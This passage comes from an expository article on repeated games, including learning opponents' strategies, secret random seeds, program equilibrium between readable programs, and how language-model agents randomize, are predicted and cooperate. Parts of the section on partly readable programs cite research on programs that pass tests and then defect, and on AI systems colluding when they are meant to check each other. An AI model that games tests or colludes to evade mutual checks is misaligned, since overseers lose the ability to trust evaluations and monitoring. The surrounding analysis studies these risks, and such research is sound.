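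Neither of Fortnow and Whang's strategies would be attractive to Player 2, who gets 0 whenever Player 1 gets 4. They show how hard it can be to learn an opponent's strategy, but they are not equilibrium strategies.

### Why matching pennies is easier to learn

In matching pennies, Fortnow and Whang obtained the opposite results:

| Player 2's strategy | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
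| Finite automaton with n states | Finding a good reply can take exponentially many rounds | A fast strategy wins every round after polynomially many |
| Polynomial-time program | Some have no computable reply that is close to the best | One computable strategy eventually wins every round |

To beat an automaton, Player 1 repeatedly plays a test sequence and uses the automaton's moves during the test to guess which state it has reached. For each pattern of moves, Player 1 stores a list of replies that have won after that pattern and extends it by one reply at a time. If a stored list loses, two states must have produced the same pattern, so Player 1 lengthens the test sequence to tell them apart. An automaton with n states has only n(n − 1)/2 pairs of states, which limits how often Player 1 has to lengthen the test. Once Player 1 has won for long enough, the automaton must be repeating a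 cycle of states, and Player 1 can repeat the winning moves forever.

Suppose Player 2 uses a polynomial-time program. Player 1 lists all such programs and assumes that Player 2 is using the first. Whenever Player 1 loses a round, they move on to the next program. Player 2's program is somewhere on the list, so the losses eventually stop. The list is far too long for a real player, so this does not contradict the hidden-seed theorem. A generator with a 128-bit seed alone adds 2¹²⁸ programs to the list, one for each seed.

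These results assume that Player 2 does not randomize during play. Fortnow and Whang give a randomizing automaton against which Player 1 has no best reply, even in matching pennies. Player 1 can get an expected 1 − 2⁻ᵏ per round by waiting k rounds before switching sides. Waiting one more round is therefore always better, but waiting forever loses every time.

The two games differ because Player 2 can reward and punish Player 1 only in the prisoner's dilemma. In matching pennies, Player 1 can get at most 1 in a round whether Player 2 shows heads or tails, so Player 1 only needs to predict Player 2's next move. In the prisoner's dilemma, Player 1 can get at most 4 if Player 2 cooperates and at most 1 if Player 2 defects, so Player 2 can make Player 1's payoff depend on what Player 1 did long ago. To reply well, Player 1 has to know how Player 2 would have responded to other moves, and trying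 them out may trigger punishment.

Fortnow and Whang's negative results apply to every game with two actions per player in which Player 1's highest payoff depends on Player 2's action. Deterrence requires the same dependence, because a player who cannot affect an opponent's highest payoff cannot threaten an opponent who can predict their moves. So in any of these games where fixed threats can work, an opponent's strategy may also be very hard to discover.

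### Learning without setting off the punishment

A player who tries to learn a trigger strategy by experiment may set it off. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, give an example in which Alice gets these payoffs:

| | Bob plays 1 | Bob plays 2 | Bob plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

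Bob may start with 1 and switch to "safe" forever if Alice ever plays 2, or he may start with 2 and switch to "safe" forever if she ever plays 1. If Alice knew which strategy he was using, she could get a payoff of 2 in every round. Since she doesn't, her first move may make him switch to "safe", which leaves her with a payoff of 1 per round. The most she can guarantee is an average payoff of 3/2, by choosing her first move at random and sticking to it.

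Fortnow and Whang account for permanent punishments by giving Player 1 a grace period. They compare Player 1 only with strategies that make the same moves in the early rounds, so mistakes in those rounds do not count against it. By this standard, a single computable strategy does as well as possible against every finite automaton. But the grace period changes only how Player 1 is judged, and Player 1 still suffers any punishment its early mistakes trigger.

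An opponent can be impossible to learn even without permanent punishments. Loftin and Oliehoek also consider strategies for Bob that always give Alice another chance. If she commits to an action from now on, her long-run average depends only on that action, whatever has happened before. But Bob can keep increasing how long she must stick to an action before his behavior settles, so she never finds out what average she would get by committing. In a game where Alice gets 1 for matching Bob's action and 0 otherwise, no learning method guarantees that she will do as well as with the best fixed action. With ten actions, Bob can hold any method to an average about 0.32 below that of the best fixed action.

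*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) investigates when such learning is possible. Learning theory usually measures a player's regret, which is how much more the player would have earned from the best fixed action if the opponents had made the same moves. This measure is misleading when opponents react to what the player does. Two tit-for-tat players in the prisoner's dilemma get 3 each per round, but each has a regret of 1 per round, because defecting against the same moves would have earned 4. But the other player would have responded by defecting too.

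Liu and colleagues therefore compare a player's results with what another strategy would have earned if the opponents had reacted to it. They prove that this kind of regret can shrink to zero per round only if the comparison strategies do not change too quickly over time, and neither they nor the opponents' strategies respond in arbitrarily different ways to different histories. Limiting memory to one round is not enough, because players can carry information forward in their own moves.

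Liu and colleagues show that low regret is possible if the effect of past rounds on a player's actions fades exponentially. This means that, for some γ below 1, the probability of any action differs by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γᴸ⁺¹) between histories with the same last L rounds. A player who copies the other's last move 90 percent of the time, and does the opposite otherwise, meets this condition with γ = 8/9. A trigger strategy never meets it, because a single defection changes the response however long ago it happened. The general proof also assumes a method for solving optimization problems that may be intractable. Liu and colleagues give more practical algorithms for a weaker measure of regret and for opponents who change their strategies slowly.

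So a player who wants others to learn its strategy by trial and error should eventually stop punishing old offences. If it relies on permanent punishment instead, it has to make the threat known beforehand.

### Known rules with no easy reply

Even a player who knows exactly how the opponent learns may be unable to calculate the best reply. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, study opponents who respond only to how often a player has used each action. Their main example is empirical risk minimization, in which the opponent chooses the action that would have earned the most against the player's past moves.

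This rule is easy to exploit in small games. Suppose the learner plays matching pennies but may also sit out a round for a tiny reward. The other player can alternate between heads and tails so that the learner repeatedly sits out one round and guesses wrong in the next. They win half the rounds and lose none, whereas no fixed mixture announced in advance would win anything on average.

Since the learner responds only to the counts, a computer can find the best sequence of moves by computing the highest payoff for every possible set of counts. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, there are only about half a million sets. But the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of actions, and Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best payoff, even in zero-sum games.

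The proof turns a logical formula into a game. The player has two actions for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false", and a single extra action called "done". The learner can also play "done", and the player wins a large prize if both do so in the same round. The payoffs ensure that after n rounds the learner will play "done" only if the player has given each of the n variables exactly one value and made the formula true, so the player must solve the formula to win the prize.

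The prize must be very large compared with the other payoffs. For a formula with 20 variables, it has to exceed 1,596 to make half of the best payoff hard to get, while no other outcome pays more than 38. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether the problem is still hard in zero-sum games with whole-number payoffs that grow more slowly than the number of rounds. (They also cite Fortnow and Whang for the existence of dominant strategies against polynomial-time opponents in both games. Fortnow and Whang proved this for matching pennies and the opposite for the prisoner's dilemma.)

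An earlier result, from *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024), covered only games that are not zero-sum. In these games, it is NP-hard to tell whether a player can win T points in T rounds against the same kind of learner or at most T − 1. A player who failed to solve this problem might lose only one point.

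The loss can be much larger against other learners. Under the multiplicative weights rule, an action's probability grows exponentially with the total it would have earned so far. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved that unless P = NP, every fast method of playing against this rule loses an amount proportional to the number of rounds in some games. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended this to every learner that rarely chooses an action whose past total is far below another's. In their games, the player must prepare the learner before collecting each reward, which can block other rewards. Choosing a large set of compatible rewards is as hard as finding a large set of points in a network with no links between them.

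Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that in zero-sum games with bounded payoffs, choosing the best reply to the learner's next move in every round is nearly optimal if the learner's regret per round approaches zero. This strategy earns at least the value of the game per round, and no strategy can beat that total by more than the learner's regret. The result is compatible with the hardness proof by Ahmadi and colleagues, because empirical risk minimization does not guarantee low regret and the payoffs in their proof are not bounded.

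### Why NP-hardness does not protect a strategy

NP-hardness is a worst-case property. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm must fail in some games, but it may succeed in most games or in the one that two players are playing. Hiding a seed requires a problem that is hard on random inputs, and P ≠ NP is not known to imply that such problems exist.

In the circuit model of the matching-pennies theorem, a circuit's design may change with n, so NP-hardness also does not rule out a profitable deviation. If the game and the learner's rule are fixed for each n, some sequence of moves is the best reply, and a polynomial-size circuit can have that sequence built in. The deviation therefore exists even if nobody could find it in a reasonable time. A secret random seed prevents this, because the player draws it only after the opponent's circuit has been designed, so the circuit cannot contain it.

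### Cooperation between readable programs

Players can also cooperate by making their strategies readable. In program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a program that receives the other's source code before choosing an action. The simplest example, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and get 3 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 1, so it is an equilibrium for both players to submit CliqueBot. This equilibrium requires no repetition, no randomness and no hardness assumption.

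CliqueBot is fragile because it defects against any program that differs from it by even a single character. Predicting what a different program will do is much harder than checking for an exact copy. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which prisoner's dilemma programs received each other's code. The analysis was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had language models write such programs for repeated games, and some parsed their opponent's code and adapted to it.

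*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that look for mathematical proofs about each other. One of them, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other program will cooperate with it. No other program can exploit it as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

The outcome between two DupocBots is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that they cooperate if k is large enough. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement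 would be true. The system can prove this from the programs' code. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that a short enough proof exists, so both programs cooperate.

A program's default action matters when it finds no proof. CupodBot, the mirror image of DupocBot, cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues prove that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when the two meet, whatever the limit k. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so a program and its mirror image must choose opposite actions. Since no program can exploit DupocBot, CupodBot must be the one that cooperates.

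Computational hardness is an obstacle for programs that try to verify what the other will do. A computer can quickly check a proof of k symbols, so if P equalled NP, it could also quickly find one. This would make verification easier, but it would also make pseudorandom punishments predictable.

### When programs are only partly readable

Players often know only part of each other's programs. Duclaux and colleagues model this with a transparency map, which determines what information each program receives about the other. The map may reveal the full code, nothing, or something in between, such as which company made the program. Each program receives this information as a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing.

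A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program they might submit and anything it might learn about the opponent, they could submit another program that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action they like. The main theorem is that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria without randomization are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

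The opponent's action can depend only on what their program can observe. So if a player switches to a program that looks the same, the opponent's action doesn't change. The player can then choose any action against it, as in the original game, so in equilibrium the player's action must already be a best reply.

Cooperation therefore depends on whether the players can see the relevant part of each other's programs, and they may learn a great deal about each other without being able to cooperate. Knowing which company made a program doesn't help if the company also makes one that defects. Testing has a similar weakness because, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, a player can submit a program that behaves well on the test inputs and defects on others. Tests deter this only if the program cannot distinguish them from the real interaction.

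The theorem does not cover cases where a player can hide some deviations but not others. Suppose a defecting program passes inspection with probability p and honest programs always pass. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the defector gets 4 if it passes and 1 if it doesn't, for an average of 1 + 3p. A cooperator gets 3, so a defector does better only if p is greater than 2/3. Inspection can therefore sustain cooperation by catching just over a third of defectors.

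In prisoner's dilemma experiments, Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. It also increased cooperation in a simulated population where more successful programs spread. They consider this a potential danger because their cooperating players represent AI systems that collude when they are supposed to check each other.

Suppose the other players can read all of a punisher's code except for a secret seed. They can check that the program cooperates until somebody deviates and then takes its moves from a pseudorandom generator, but they cannot predict those moves. This works only if the seed does not affect whether the program cooperates before anyone deviates. Otherwise the punisher could choose a seed that makes the program defect, and nobody could detect this by reading the code.

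## Do the assumptions hold for AI agents?

Most AI agents are language models connected to tools such as web browsers and program interpreters. The equivalence theorem matters to them only if they are short of random bits, and an agent that can run code has plenty. A million rounds of matching pennies take a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which an ordinary computer can produce in a fraction of a second. An agent that uses these bits as coin flips can play the equilibrium whether or not one-way functions exist.

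Operating systems usually gather a few hundred bits of physical noise and stretch them with a cipher, so an agent that asks the system for random numbers is already using a pseudorandom generator to choose its moves. If the cipher failed, the agent could take its bits directly from a physical source, which would easily be fast enough to supply one bit per move.

### Choosing moves by writing text

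Agents don't always use the random bits available to them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and a separate program, the sampler, draws one. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the sampler favours likely tokens. At temperature 0, the sampler always picks the most likely one. A model could flip a fair coin by giving "heads" and "tails" equal probabilities, but few models do this reliably on request.

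*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. In one task, the models had to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, which ranged from 1 to 99 percent. When they reasoned before answering, their choices missed the stated probabilities by 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points on average. Four of the six models always chose the more likely letter, unless the two were equally likely.

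When the models could see their own earlier choices, they looked more random but were no harder to predict. Over ten decisions with equal probabilities, five of the models came close to an even split, but they switched letters 80 to 99 percent of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas ten fair coin flips split evenly only about a quarter of the time. An opponent who always expected a switch would guess these five models' next choices correctly at least 80 percent of the time, and a punisher that predictable could not enforce cooperation in the earlier game with heads and tails.

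The models also played a one-shot variant of matching pennies. In one version, the player who wants to match wins $80 for matching on one side, $20 for matching on the other and $10 for a mismatch. The opponent gets $20 for a mismatch and $10 for a match. In equilibrium, the first player still chooses each side half the time, because any other mixture would let the opponent profit. With prizes in these proportions, all six models chose the side with the big prize at least 95 percent of the time, much as people had in an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt. An opponent who expects this can earn at least $19.50 on average, instead of $15 in equilibrium. In many of the replies that Foster read, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly but still chose a single side.

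Foster then offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. In the task with stated probabilities, all six used it almost every time, and their average error fell to between 0.9 and 3 points, about what chance alone would produce. They often didn't use it in the game. Gemma 4 drew a number in 98 percent of decisions when the prizes were symmetric, but in 7 percent when one prize was larger than the rest. Opponents could still earn about 4 to 14 percent more than their equilibrium payoff against four of the models. Foster found no statistically significant gain against Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna.

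Models can also randomize without a tool. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, asked models to write a random string and then calculate their choice from it, for example by adding the character codes and taking the remainder after division by three. This works because the biases of individual characters largely cancel. If each code is odd with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the probability that the sum of ten codes is odd is within about 0.00005 of one half.

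Misaki and Akiba tested the string method in rock-paper-scissors against ten bots designed to exploit patterns, with 100 rounds per match. Only the bots could see the whole history of play. The model roughly broke even with the string method, did worse when told to choose at random, and lost consistently when it could choose freely. But the bots only looked for patterns in the moves, so breaking even against them is much weaker evidence than surviving an attack by cryptographers.

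An opponent who wants to exploit a model's biases may need to know how its operator phrased the instructions. In coin tosses reported in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models were close to fair in one language and nearly always gave the same answer in another. When asked for a random whole number from −10 to 10, most models favoured 3, 7, −3 and −7.

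### What the opponent can see

A seed protects a player only while it stays secret, and software can leak secrets in ways that a human mind does not. An opponent may have the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), its logs, or a copy of the whole running agent.

An opponent who has a model's weights and prompt can calculate the probability of every move. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) gave an adversary this information in 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors. If the model was 90 percent likely to play rock, the adversary played paper. The experiment compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with models that companies had trained further as assistants. All the assistants became more deterministic in some rounds than the base models ever did.

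An opponent with the model's weights can compute the probability of each move, but not which move the model will sample. If each of three moves has a probability of one third, the weights give the opponent no advantage, because the sampler's random bits still decide the move. At temperature 0 the model doesn't sample, so anyone who can run it on the same prompt can compute its move in advance. Misaki and Akiba found that even at temperature 0, models wrote strings that were harder to compress when they reasoned for longer. Such strings may look random, but an opponent with the weights can reproduce them.

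Opponents can sometimes predict the output of random-number tools too. Foster's software computed each random number from a master seed, a label for the decision and the count of draws so far, so that other researchers could check the experiment. The paper prints the six master seeds, ten-digit numbers that appear to begin with a date. In a real contest, an opponent who knew the method could reproduce every draw after trying a few thousand likely seeds.

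*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) points out a similar danger when models write their own code. Programmers commonly fix the seed so that a program gives the same results each time, and a model that does the same gets the same "random" number in every fresh run. Strong models can also work through a generator's arithmetic in their own text, but they must keep track of the generator's state between calls, and producing the extra text takes a lot of computation.

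| What the opponent has | If the model samples its move | If the agent uses a random-number generator |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and prompt | The odds of each move, or the move itself at temperature 0 | The odds only |
| Logs of past moves | Habits such as alternating | Nothing useful, if the generator is secure |
| A full copy, including the state of the generator | Every move | Every move until the generator takes in new noise |

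A copy of the weights alone is less dangerous than a full copy, because two instances of a model with independent seeds cannot predict each other's draws. An operator who duplicates a running agent should therefore give each copy a new seed. The agent's written reasoning also has to stay private until the agent has moved. With the string method, for instance, anyone who reads the string before then can calculate the move.

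### Hard to interpret does not mean hard to predict

Researchers cannot yet fully explain how a large language model arrives at its answers, but this does not make its moves as unpredictable as the output of a pseudorandom generator. An opponent that has the weights and the prompt can predict the moves by running the model. Without them, it can often use another model instead, because models trained on similar text behave alike.

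Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, measured how alike AI models are by asking 105 of them for one-word answers in 96 categories, usually eight times each. When asked to name a tree, the models said "oak" 95 percent of the time. When asked to pick any word at all, they chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. In 28 of the categories, a single answer made up at least 80 percent of responses. An opponent who had never seen a particular model could therefore often guess its answer from other models' answers.

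A model also may have no information about its own behavior that an outsider couldn't learn. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict their own behavior and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Earlier experiments on this question had mixed results.

Another method uses activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) reports that activations from Qwen2.5, recorded as it read a prompt, could be used to predict the activations of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 as they answered. These forecasts describe the range of answers a model might give, so they are closer to estimating the probabilities of different answers than to predicting the specific answer.

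In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tried to predict the decisions of AI agents in bargaining games. Students had built the 91 agents for a competition, using Gemini 2.5 Flash or its lighter version with different prompts and control programs. They trained the predictor on games between 13 other language models. It could also use the internal state of a small language model that read the conversation.

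The predictor had to estimate how likely an agent was to accept an offer. Given one offer that the agent accepted and one that it rejected, the best version rated the accepted offer higher 67 percent of the time before seeing any of that agent's games, and 83 percent after seeing 16. This measures how well it ranks offers, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of moves a player guesses correctly in matching pennies. Gemini 2.5 Flash did about six points worse when simply asked for a prediction after 16 games. The small model's internal state was also more useful than its stated answer. The typical error in predicting the agent's next offer for splitting $10,000 was $473 after 16 games.

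Predictors can also be short programs. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and improves programs, to search for programs that predict each model's next move. These programs predicted moves substantially better than assuming that all three were equally likely. After refitting, the programs found for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 each predicted the other two models well too.

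Predictable play made sense for these models because all the bots had patterns to exploit, and the best reply to a pattern also follows a pattern. The three models found the simpler bots' patterns sooner than people did, so a predictable agent is likely to meet opponents that can exploit it.

None of these agents had a secret seed. If an agent chooses its moves using a good cipher with a secret key, researchers can't predict those moves even if they understand every part of its network. Without a cipher or random bits, the network's size and obscurity don't guarantee that its moves are unpredictable.

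### Cooperation between predictable agents

In the prisoner's dilemma, players can cooperate without secrets because defection is an effective punishment even when everyone can foresee it. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, some against GPT-5.2 and some against another person. Each player got 30 if both cooperated and 17 if both defected, while a lone defector got 37 and the other player got 0. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8. A trigger strategy can sustain cooperation if this probability is at least 0.35, so the threat of defection was more than strong enough.

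People who could not communicate with GPT-5.2 cooperated in 49 percent of rounds. A single chat before the first round raised this to 84 percent, and a chat before every round raised it to only 85 percent. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least nine out of ten games, mostly played tit-for-tat and rarely defected first. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one conversation was enough because the AI was so predictable. When people chatted before every round, cooperation was about 8 percentage points lower with another person than with the AI, although the difference faded in later games.

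Language models also cooperate with each other. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could exchange messages cooperated 89 to 95 percent of the time through round 15 of a prisoner's dilemma. They weren't told how long the game would last, so the argument for defecting that works backward from a known last round did not apply. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies, and the models did about as well as the best of those strategies. Singh describes the models as nice (they tended not to defect first), provocable (they retaliated when the other player defected) and generous (they were willing to forgive).

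The models do not always cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games, and all of them consistently defected when they played only once. They cooperated when the games were repeated, but much less when their partners varied. Contracts and mediators were the most effective at producing cooperation. The contracts made payments depend on the players' actions, and a mediator was a third party that could choose moves for the players according to a plan everyone knew in advance. Both make the consequences of an action easier to foresee. The models usually justified their choices at least partly by self-interest.

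Some of the cooperation may be habit rather than a response to the threat of punishment. A player who cooperates only to avoid future losses should cooperate less when the game is likely to end soon. But Anwar and Georgalos cite an experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 did not respond to changes in the chance of another round. *The Memory Curse* (2026) studied seven models in games that continued with probability 0.99 for up to 500 rounds, and found that remembering more of the past made agents less willing to cooperate.

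Knowing that the partner is a copy has no consistent effect either. In the two-player games of *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 generally contributed less to a common pot when researchers told them they were playing against themselves. In a four-player version, Sonnet 4 contributed more.

In all the repeated prisoner's dilemmas, a player could punish simply by defecting. The results therefore fit the theory that players cooperate because they can foresee how others will respond, as does the finding by Duclaux and colleagues that transparency increases cooperation. None of the experiments tested a threat that works only if the punisher is unpredictable. Given how the models in Foster's experiments chose their moves, such a threat would probably fail unless the agent used a random-number generator to carry it out.

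### When a stronger AI advises both sides

Players with limited computing power might also get help from a more powerful AI. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) model this as a one-shot zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker. An AI with unlimited computing power gives advice that both can read, because it cannot tell them apart. They prove that if the advice always lets the defender work out an optimal strategy, it always lets the attacker do so too.

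The proof assumes that the attacker can solve any problem the defender can, as well as systems of linear equations. The attacker can therefore use the advice to find the defender's optimal mixture of moves, and then identify the replies that hold the defender to the value of the game. Finally, it mixes these replies so that all the moves in the defender's mixture do equally well, which only requires solving linear equations. This works in almost every game, failing only when payoffs coincide in special ways.

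In an example by Mattsson and colleagues, the defender divides guards of different strengths between a left target and a right target. The attacker strikes one target with half the guards' total strength, and the stronger side wins. The defender wins ties on the right, while a coin toss decides ties on the left. If the guards' strengths are 5, 4, 3 and 2, the defender can put a total strength of 7 at each target, and should do so two thirds of the time. If the strengths are 5, 4, 4 and 1, an even split is impossible.

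With many guards, deciding whether an even split exists is an NP-complete problem, so a fast method for it would prove that P = NP. But an optimal strategy for the defender shows whether one exists. If that strategy includes even splits, the attacker should strike the left target two thirds of the time, and otherwise half the time.

This kind of advice would not harm players in matching pennies. Both already know that the best strategy is to flip a fair coin, and knowing the strategy doesn't reveal how the coin will land. Polynomial-time players don't need the advice in any game with an ordinary payoff table, because they can solve the game themselves. In their main theorem, Mattsson and colleagues consider weaker players, who can solve linear equations but perhaps not every problem solvable in polynomial time.

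A powerful adviser would be a greater threat to a player who relies on a short seed. After watching enough moves, the adviser could find the seed by trying every possibility and then publish it. Even a slow opponent could then predict the rest of the game. The theorem does not cover this case, because it concerns a single round and rules out secret keys. Mattsson and colleagues mention that the AI adviser could encrypt its advice with the defender's public key, but it would first have to know which key was the defender's.

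### How safe the hardness assumptions are

The theorems give no safe seed length, so engineers choose key lengths based on the best known attacks. Suppose the best attack on a cipher with a 128-bit key is to try keys one by one. A billion machines that each test a billion keys per second could try about 2⁸⁰ keys in two weeks, with a 2⁻⁴⁸ chance of finding the right one. Even if success meant winning every round, the expected gain in a million rounds of matching pennies would be less than a hundred-millionth of a point. This estimate depends on nobody having a better attack.

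Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, refuted two other hardness assumptions that computer scientists had used to derive many results. The first was that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n² steps. The second was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network takes about n³. The new algorithms reduce the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first algorithm saves about 1 percent of the steps, ignoring constant factors.

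These algorithms do not help anyone invert a one-way function. Both problems already had polynomial-time solutions, and the hypotheses were only about how large the polynomial must be. If a polynomial-time method could turn a solver for either problem into an inverter, the old solvers would already make one-way functions impossible.

| Assumption | Its use in repeated games | Standing in December 2026 |
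|---|---|---|
| One-way functions | Short secret seeds | Unproved, not refuted |
| Public-key encryption | Sharing a seed in public | Unproved, not refuted |
| Exponentially secure one-way functions | The graded-puzzle game with no equilibrium | Unproved, with fewer candidates since the exponential-time hypothesis fell |
| The two hypotheses on number triples and shortest routes | None | Refuted |

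The refutation is still a reason for caution, because an internal Anthropic model found the original proof, and AI could also find attacks on ciphers. Basu and Sabin reported in 2026 that AI had not publicly broken any widely used encryption, but a laboratory or government that found an attack might keep it secret.

Public-key encryption is more vulnerable to quantum computers than ordinary ciphers are. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA with an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted a replacement, ML-KEM, in 2024. In the middle version of ML-KEM, a public key and an encrypted message together take 18,176 bits, compared with 4,096 in the earlier RSA example. If A and B had to exchange them through their moves at one bit per round, C would accept 0.6 only if the game lasted more than 81,000 rounds on average, compared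 with about 18,000 for RSA. AI agents that can message each other directly could exchange the same data before the next round, even if C reads every message.
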